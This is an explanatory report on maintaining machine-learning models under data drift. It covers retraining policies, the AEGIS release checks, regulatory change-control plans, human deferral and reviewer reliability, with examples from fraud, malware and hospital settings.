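*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested 128 pairs of model and dataset and found that performance declined over time in 91% of them. This is good evidence that decline is common when nobody updates a model. The percentage doesn't show how large the declines were, or whether retraining would have reversed them. The pairs are also not independent, because several models were tested on the same datasets.

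Newer studies have more mixed results. The hospital models that Kopanitsa followed soon became badly calibrated, but for six months they ranked patients almost as well as before. Warnings from the veterans' score that Kolla and colleagues studied became less reliable mainly because the outcome became rarer.

Retraining can also make a model worse. Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, tested methods for spotting unusual readings in computer systems. One method looks for departures from a signal's usual frequencies. On web traffic, its F1 score was 0.25 without updates but 0.19 when retrained on recent data only, apparently because it needed the longer history.

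### Schedules, alarms and automatic updates

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues also compared scheduled retraining with retraining after drift alarms, using a neural network that did benefit from updates. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison on Android malware. The first row of the table shows accuracy, and the others show F1 scores.

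| Task | Never updated | Retrained after alarms | Retrained on a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling malware families apart | 0.825 | 0.948 | 0.967 |
| Unusual web traffic | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Unusual server activity | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Scheduled retraining performed best in all three tests. Retraining only when a detector raised an alarm gave most of the same benefit in two of them, and in the malware test it also required 58% less retraining. On web traffic it gave less than half of the benefit, possibly because the detector missed some changes.

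The malware figures are optimistic because Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the models on the test data, which they acknowledge gives an upper bound on performance. They also chose the detector's settings after seeing the results, and had labels immediately for every retraining. The ranking of retraining methods doesn't hold in every setting either. In the hospital simulation by Subasri and colleagues, retraining after alarms beat retraining at fixed intervals.

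Retraining on a schedule lets staff know when each batch of data will arrive and plan time to check it. A drift alarm can come at any time and shows only that the data have changed, so an operator who retrains at once may train the model on readings from a faulty sensor.

Automatic updating, in which new versions go live without anyone's approval, removes every delay except the wait for labels. It also lets corrupted data affect live decisions before anyone has examined the data. When labels take weeks, the time saved by skipping a one-day review is rarely worth that risk. An operator can instead retrain on a schedule, investigate when an alarm goes off, and require every new version to pass the same checks.

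### Checking a new version

A fixed reference set lets the operator compare all versions on the same cases, but real drift makes it outdated. If a bank recorded its set before thieves moved from online payments to shops, the old rule of flagging online payments would still score best on it, and the bank would reject a better rule if it relied on the set alone.

Recent labelled cases reflect current conditions, but their labels may be incomplete, altered by treatment or planted by an opponent. If an opponent has poisoned both the training data and the recent test cases, the resulting model will pass the test. Cases chosen at random for auditing are safer to test on. A new version that does better on recent cases and worse on old ones may have adapted correctly or learned from bad data, so someone has to find out what changed before releasing it.

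Subgroup tests are meant to detect harm that doesn't show up in an average, but results for small groups are noisy. If a model finds 70% of sepsis cases and a subgroup contains only 50 such cases, chance can move the measured figure by about 13 percentage points either way. Testing many subgroups also makes it likely that some will fail by chance.

In a silent trial, the new version processes live cases but nobody sees its predictions. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, recommend this as the first stage of release for software that examines tissue samples. The trial can reveal slow responses, incompatible data and poor accuracy on current cases. They caution that it can't show whether the software changes doctors' decisions, saves time or helps patients. Because nobody acts on the predictions, a silent trial of a fraud model also can't show how fraudsters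 will respond to it.

A staged release then applies the new version to a small share of cases, which limits the damage from a bad version but also means that evidence about it accumulates more slowly. If the bank with 48 frauds a day starts with 5% of its payments, those payments will include about 72 frauds in a month. That is probably enough to detect a fall in the share caught from 75% to 60%, but not a fall to 70%.

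To roll back an update, the operator has to keep the old version working and decide beforehand what would justify restoring it. The old version may be outdated by then. Restoring it also leaves any bad data in the training set, so the next version may have the same fault unless someone removes that data.

### AEGIS, a worked example

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a system that combines several of these checks for medical models. They tested it with a simple sepsis model and records of 20,336 intensive care patients from one hospital, 4,067 of whom formed the fixed reference set. After each retraining, the system decides whether to release the new version by running through these checks in order:

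1. It rejects the version if sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases found, is below 0.65 on the reference set. Other measures have minimum values too.
2. It asks for clinical review if sensitivity is below 0.66, if specificity (the share of patients without sepsis whom the model correctly leaves unflagged) is below 0.60, or if sensitivity is more than 0.015 below the first version's 0.723.
3. It gives conditional approval, with extra monitoring, if between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted in the newest batch.
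4. Otherwise it approves the version.

Separately, the system raises an alarm about the model in use if that model does badly on the newest batch or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. The table shows the eleven assessments.

| Assessment | Data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Inputs shifted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Same hospital | 0.723–0.753 | 0.926–0.933 | 0% | Approve |
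| 6 | Batch from another hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 41% | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Clean batch, but other hospital's cases in training data | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 cases with extreme values | 0.697 | 0.956 | 100% | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean batch | 0.824 | 0.856 | 3% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted cases | 0.428 | 0.999 | 100% | Reject, with alarm |

Afdideh and colleagues designed the last five assessments to produce particular decisions, so the results show that the rules work as written but don't show whether they would catch unplanned problems. The results do show the value of several checks, because with only the minimum values, the system would have stopped assessment 10 and approved all the others without flagging any problems.

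In the eighth assessment, the system approved a model without review even though its sensitivity was lower than in the seventh and 0.026 below the first version's. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the alarm suspends the comparison with the first version, because a replacement is more urgent when the current model is at risk. But 100 distorted cases were enough to trigger the alarm, so an attacker who could supply them could make it easier for a weaker model to pass.

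The seventh assessment was close. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the reference set, they got the same decision only 59% of the time. The limits on specificity were so loose that the ninth assessment passed even though false alarms among patients without sepsis had risen to 14.4%, from 6.7% with the first version.

The tenth shows why the choice of measure matters. The rejected version missed 57% of sepsis cases because its cutoff for flagging patients had become far too strict. It would still have passed a check based only on how well it ranked patients, since its AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.922 for the first version.

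In this experiment, every batch joined the training data whatever the system decided. The corrupted cases made up just over half of the training set by the tenth assessment, and rejecting the model did not remove them. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning aimed at a small group could leave the overall figures unchanged. They propose comparing new versions with older validated ones and investigating sudden disagreements, but have not tested this.

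A more realistic test applied the drift check to batches of patients from a second hospital. The check reached the 30% threshold in none of the batches of 100 patients, 11% of the batches of 200, and all of the batches of 500. It raised no false alarms in 100 batches of each size from the original hospital. A small hospital would therefore have to pool several months of patients or lower the threshold. Like any input test, the check also misses real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

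A second experiment used a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, scored from 0 to 1 by how well its outlines match those of experts. The seventh update scored 0.742 on the reference set. The system rejected the next five updates because they scored only 0.698 to 0.723 on it. One of these, the eleventh, scored 0.931 on the newest scans, compared with 0.892 for the seventh. The data combined scans taken before surgery with scans taken after treatment, so the later models may have improved on one kind of patient and worsened on the other. The newest scans may also have been easier. Whether the rejections were right depends on which patients the hospital expects to treat.

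Allowing a small decline at each update can let a larger decline accumulate. Afdideh and colleagues found that with a tolerance of about 0.019, the system would have approved all five rejected versions. Because each approved version becomes the standard for the next, the score could have fallen from 0.742 to 0.698 without any single step exceeding the tolerance. A pump monitor with a moving baseline misses slow wear in the same way. Comparing every new version with the best earlier score would prevent this gradual decline, but it would also make a stale reference set a greater obstacle to updates.

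### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a company that wants to make a significant change to a medical device generally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets the company get approval for planned changes when it first applies. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final guidance, August 2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects.

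FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the version issued in December 2024, explains the process. A company may release a change without a new application only if its change plan lists the change and the company follows the plan's methods and meets its performance targets. A retrained model that misses a target therefore falls outside the plan, even if the plan allowed retraining. If another company seeks clearance by comparing its device with this one, it must use the version from before any changes under the plan. This prevents a series of small declines from lowering the standard for later devices.

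The FDA doesn't rule out automatic updates. Carvalho (2025) writes in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* that a plan should state whether changes will be automatic, manual or both, and whether all sites will get the same version. The company still has to set the acceptance criteria and test method beforehand. Afdideh and colleagues write that, in practice, companies generally lock medical models once they are on the market.

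Few companies use predetermined change control plans, which are optional. Of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a research letter covered in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 72% of those plans, public documents covered all four elements assessed, including how the company would notify users. The letter describes the low use as a possible missed opportunity and says the barriers remain unidentified. Timing may be part of the explanation, since the first final guidance came out only in December 2024. Some companies may also have had no changes planned.

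The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach in less detail. Under Article 43(4), a provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning after release can describe planned changes in its technical documentation at the first conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the law). Those changes then don't count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. Carvalho objects that the Act doesn't make clear what counts as substantial. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later learning and, where appropriate, to take measures against data poisoning.

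According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Makers of these devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Afdideh and colleagues note that no EU law yet offers an equivalent of the FDA's plans.

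### Faster updates or locked models

Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, argue for medical systems that learn continually from new patients and from the staff who use them. Hospitals could update today's locked models from time to time, but the paper finds few examples in practice. Locking a model doesn't keep the whole system constant, because staff change how they use it and the mix of patients shifts. The paper points to adaptive clinical trials, which for more than 30 years have used incoming results to decide which treatment the next patients get.

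The main argument for locking a model is that evidence of safety applies only to the version tested. If a hospital updates its model every week, a year-long trial covers 52 versions, and perhaps none of them will still be in use when the results appear. When hospitals update their models locally, good results at one may not apply to the version at another. Rosenthal and colleagues would instead evaluate the whole system, including its method of updating, while it is in use. This evaluation can show that the method has worked well on average, but it can't guarantee that the next version is safe. They accept that the risks of continual learning might outweigh its benefits in surgical robots and in systems that act without human supervision.

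The case for updating quickly is strongest in payment fraud, where opponents look for gaps in any fixed model and a bank can often refund a customer after a mistake. Even there, updating much faster than labels arrive gains little. When a model monitors a machine that wears over time, a locked baseline is the safer default. A hospital has reason to be more cautious than a bank, because it can't reverse a death and its records may not show whether the last update helped. It can still prepare updates regularly if it tests each one on current patients and measures how patients fare when staff use the updated model.

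## Human judgment on individual cases

Even a well-tested version of a model handles some cases badly, and most operators pass some of these to people, a practice researchers call deferral. Under drift, people also supply labels for the next update and notice facts missing from the model's inputs. For example, an investigator who phones a cardholder about a payment decides whether to block the card, produces a label, and may learn that the customer is travelling.

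The riskiest payments are often not the ones that would improve the model most when checked. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) tests a compromise in which investigators use part of their daily quota of checks for exploration, checking payments chosen to improve the model. The paper rules out choosing every check at random because, if 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, 100 random checks a day would find about one fraud every five days.

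### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic case for overruling a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula, because it has no input for broken legs and was fitted to people who mostly didn't have one. A technician who knows that someone knocked a pump's sensor that morning has similar grounds for overruling a model, as does a nurse who sees that a patient has turned grey.

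Meehl nevertheless thought that people should rarely override formulas. His book reviewed 16 to 20 comparisons, depending on which he counted, and in all but one the formula roughly matched or beat the clinicians. Those studies compared people with formulas but did not test overrides. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to override a formula do so too often, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones.

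Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and 20 of its 100 errors involve a real broken leg, meaning a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. If staff overrule it only in those 20 cases, they cut the errors to 80. If they also overrule it in 60 cases that just feel unusual, and the formula was right in 54 of them, they correct 6 errors and add 54. The total rises to 128, compared with 100 if they had never overruled the formula.

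Under drift, one fact missing from the model can justify overriding it in many cases. If a hospital changes a blood test and every patient's readings shift, doctors may be right to distrust the model in hundreds of cases, but overruling it each time is a poor repair. Staff should record the reason for each override so that the operator can spot recurring reasons and add the missing facts to the model.

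### More alerts than people can check

A hypothetical bank handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments. That gives 800 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, or 10,790 in all, so only 7.4% of the alerts are fraud. If each alert takes five minutes to check, reviewers spend about 900 hours a day, or more than an hour for every fraud found.

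Small changes in the false-alarm rate matter more than large changes in the share of frauds caught. If drift raises the rate from 1% to 2%, review time grows to about 1,730 hours, even though the model finds no more fraud. If the bank could lower the rate to 0.1% without missing more fraud, review would take 150 hours, and 44% of alerts would be correct. In practice, a stricter threshold usually misses more fraud.

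The gap can be even wider in malware detection. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *DRMD*, cite estimates that up to 10,000 new apps reach the Google Play store each day, and that an average company can examine about 80 samples a day by hand. (Amalapuram and colleagues give the same figure for a single analyst.)

### Choosing which cases to defer

The oldest rule defers the cases in which the model has least confidence. If it gives one payment a 45% chance of fraud and another a 1% chance, a person checks the first. This rule takes no account of whether the person would do better. The theory of "learning to defer" adds that comparison. For a case x, the model should defer if

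P(person is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x)

A case should go to a person when people are more likely than the model to get it right. The model should therefore decide a case if its confidence is 70% and people get such cases right only 65% of the time, but a person should decide if the model's confidence is 90% and people are right 97% of the time.

The choice of which cases to check should depend on the money at stake as well as the model's uncertainty. Suppose a bank would otherwise approve a $50 payment with a 30% chance of fraud and a $3,000 payment with a 4% chance. The model is less certain about the first, but the expected losses are $15 and $120. If an investigator stops 80% of frauds and each check costs $5, checking the small payment saves $7 on average and checking the large one saves $91.

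*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, adds limits on each analyst's time. The system estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, then assigns a whole batch at once. Suppose Ann judges 95% of gift-card cases and 90% of travel cases correctly, Ben judges 90% and 60% correctly, and each has time for one case. If Ann gets the gift-card case, which she is best at, Ben gets the travel case, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Swapping the cases raises it to 1.8.

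In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, this method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The simulated analysts' mistakes depended on the details of each case, which is more realistic than random error, but no real analysts took part. Alves and colleagues also warn against training a model to specialise in the cases it will decide itself, because if several analysts are away, it will also have to decide cases outside that specialism.

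### Confidence after the data change

Under drift, a model can be confident and wrong. After the thieves in the earlier example moved to shops, a model trained before the move would still be most confident about shop payments. If the least certain cases were deferred to staff, they would review the online payments, and 40 of the 48 daily frauds would get through. The expected-benefit rule fails too, because it relies on the same estimates.

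A system can also defer cases that look unfamiliar. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, plan to do this with conformal evaluation. The method gives each new file a strangeness score and compares that score with those of a reference set. If a file is stranger than nearly all the reference files with the same predicted class, the system flags it for review.

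However, the paper's strangeness score comes only from the detector's own output, so a file with an unusual structure would score low if the detector confidently classified it as harmless. Measuring unfamiliarity from the inputs would catch some of these files, but it would also flag a lot of harmless new software. The paper presents a design and a test plan but no results.

### Using reviewers' time for decisions or for labels

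In the DRMD tests, the researchers trained a detector on one year of Android apps and tested it on the following years. Each month it could decline to classify the apps it was least certain about, retrain on labels for apps it was uncertain about, or do both. The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100), averaged over the test period, for the more detailed of two ways to describe an app.

| Apps withheld per month | Apps labelled for retraining per month | Score, 2021–23 apps | Score, 2014–18 apps |
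|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.8 | 58.0 |
| 400 | 0 | 74.9 | 62.7 |
| 0 | 400 | 77.4 | 73.4 |
| 400 | 400 | 86.0 | 77.5 |

In both datasets, analysts' time was more useful when their labels were used to retrain the detector. For the older apps, withholding 400 apps a month improved the score by less than 5 points, while retraining on 400 labels improved it by more than 15. Retraining can help more because a label can improve later decisions, while withholding an app affects only the decision on that app. The experiment doesn't measure human skill, because it treats the analysts' labels as correct and the benefit of withholding comes from removing hard cases from the set the detector classifies.

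The researchers also had the detector learn when to withhold judgment, then retrained it only on the apps it had withheld judgment on. With a high penalty for withholding, it did so on fewer than three of the older apps a month. Its score was 53.7, lower than with no withholding or retraining. Adding other uncertain apps to bring the monthly total to 50 raised the score to 68.2. This is the selective labels problem again, and the operator can limit it by setting a minimum number of cases for people to label.

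### Making automation depend on fresh evidence

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, makes automation conditional on recent random audits. A fixed model scores each payment, and the bank wants to approve low scores, block high ones and send the rest to analysts. Before it may approve payments below some score automatically, the audits have to show that

upper bound on the audited error rate + (allowed change per day × average age of the audits) ≤ risk limit

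The upper bound allows for chance in the audit sample, and the second term allows for drift since the audits. If no threshold passes, analysts decide every payment.

On the first test day in a set of online payments, 6,643 audits averaging 15 days old had found 85 frauds, or 1.28%. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.91%, below the 2% limit, so the bank could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments automatically. Analysts had to decide on the other 490 and audit 308 of the approved ones. Of the approved payments, 1.48% turned out to be fraudulent.

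This calculation assumed no drift. If the bank had allowed for a rise of only 0.01 percentage points a day, the total would have been 2.06%, and this threshold would have failed. Over the whole test, the bank could automate 84% of payments with no allowance, 53% with an allowance of 0.02 points a day, and none with 0.1 points.

The allowance has to come from outside the data. Deng proves that scores and past labels together can't guarantee the current error rate without some assumption about how outcomes can change, much as inputs alone can't reveal a reversal in P(Y|X). In simulations where the true risk was slightly over the limit, the method wrongly permitted automation at most 4% of the time with the correct allowance, but up to 61% of the time with an allowance half that size.

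Audits also use up the time that automation is meant to save. With 5% of the online payments audited, people had to check 27% of all payments, because so few audits provided too little evidence to justify automating more. Auditing 10% lowered this to 23%, and auditing 30% raised it to 38%. In a second dataset, of card payments, people had to check 46% on average, but in at least one simulated hour in twenty the method sent every payment to analysts. A bank with only enough staff for an average hour could not have checked them all. The study simulated its audits on old data and assumed that the labels were correct, so it doesn't show how real analysts would cope.

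### Whether people do better than the model

Sending a case to a person helps only if the person is more reliable than the model at that moment. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform people alone when they were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This suggests that human review becomes more valuable as drift makes a model worse, although few of the experiments involved drift.

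De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an American child-welfare hotline whose software had miscalculated some of the risk scores it showed to staff. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had information from the calls that the score did not reflect, which an investigator who sees only the model's inputs would lack.

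People also become less reliable during a day's work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, which means false alarms rose from 17% to 28% of healthy women. Their method adjusts the deferral rule to the expert's recent accuracy, so a tired expert gets fewer cases.

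In an image-labelling test modelled on three real annotators, this method raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a rule that ignored time. Most of the gain came from learning each annotator's usual pattern in advance, and removing feedback about the annotator's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The method assumes that the relation between images and labels stays fixed, so these results don't cover cases where the model and the reviewer both get worse. It can also measure the expert's accuracy only on deferred cases, so if it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it may not detect when she has recovered. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies a harder problem, in which experts' availability changes as well as their accuracy.

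### Over-reliance, alert fatigue and loss of skill

Reviewers provide little protection if they copy the model's mistakes. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
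|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The experiment used far more wrong suggestions than a good model would produce in real use, where people have less reason to look for errors because they are rarer.

Alert fatigue is the opposite problem, in which people stop responding to warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit. Repeated reminders also lowered acceptance, but there was no sign that clinicians became less responsive to a new alert simply as time passed. Removing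 duplicate and low-value alerts may therefore help more than replacing familiar ones. At the large bank, an investigator who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 93% of the time, so a high accuracy score does not show that an investigator is reading the alerts.

Loss of skill takes longer to notice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

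This result is worrying because these experienced doctors would take over if the AI failed. The cause is less clear, since patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and the mix of patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off. Either way, an operator that relies on people as a fallback should have them handle some cases without the model and measure how well they do.

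### Reviewers' mistakes as training data

Investigators' verdicts become training labels, so their mistakes can affect later predictions. Suppose the large bank's investigators check all 10,790 alerts, recognise 90% of frauds, and mistake 2% of honest payments for fraud. They produce 720 correct fraud labels and about 200 false ones. Most of the alerts are honest payments, so even this low error rate makes 22% of the fraud labels wrong. A model trained on these labels may then send investigators more honest payments like the ones they mislabelled.

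The investigators also label 80 frauds as genuine. If they made those mistakes because the model's score was low, the labels mostly repeat the model's predictions. A hospital has the same problem when a doctor's diagnosis follows the software's suggestion and then serves as the label. The operator would measure close agreement between the model and the labels, and training on those labels would carry the old errors into the next version.

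A second check helps if it is independent. Suppose another investigator spends about 77 hours rechecking the 920 fraud labels without seeing the first verdicts or the model's scores. If the two investigators' mistakes are unrelated, the second repeats only 4 of the 200 false labels and confirms 648 of the 720 correct ones. A senior colleague can settle the remaining 268 cases, on which the two disagree.

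But mistakes are usually related. If half of the 200 false labels came from payments that any investigator would misjudge, at least 100 would remain after the second check. Better evidence, such as a call to the cardholder or a biopsy, is then more useful than another opinion. The bank should also let a later dispute overrule an investigator's "genuine" label. To check label quality with less work, it can mix cases with known outcomes into the queue and measure each reviewer's error rate. Mou and colleagues caution that such records could be used to monitor individual workers, and want them used only for deferral.

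### When to wait for a person

Some people argue that human review is too slow against automated opponents. A card payment needs an answer within seconds, and a program can try many variations of an attack while an investigator makes one phone call. Alerts can also wait in a queue for much longer than the check takes. If the large bank has 100 investigators who each work eight hours a day and spend five minutes on each alert, they can check 9,600 alerts a day, 1,190 fewer than arrive. After ten days the backlog is 11,900 alerts, and a new one waits more than a working day.

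Others argue that a model should not adapt without review, because an opponent may have planted the data it learns from. They have a strong point about scale, since an error the model learns affects every similar payment until someone notices, whereas a wrong decision on a single payment affects one customer.

The arguments for speed and for review mostly apply to different decisions. Speed matters most for actions on single cases that the operator can undo, such as holding a payment or quarantining a file. A person can check a sample afterwards and release the legitimate ones. Review matters most before the model accepts something new as normal, because a mistake there can let a slow data-poisoning attack succeed or hide a worn bearing. Delaying that acceptance by a few days usually causes some false alarms, which are a nuisance but seldom disastrous.

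During an attack, a bank may need to let its system tighten a threshold without waiting for approval. An attacker could exploit this to make the system decline honest customers, so the tighter threshold should expire after a few hours unless a person renews it. The system should not be able to make the threshold looser than normal on its own.

Human judgment can play a larger role where no opponent adapts quickly. When a bearing wears over months, a technician has plenty of time to inspect it before anyone changes the baseline, although a sudden dangerous vibration may justify an automatic shutdown. In a hospital, a sepsis warning should reach the ward immediately because it only prompts someone to check the patient. Doctors should never withdraw treatment in response to a forecast of death without making their own judgment, which protects the patient only if they form it before seeing the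 forecast.
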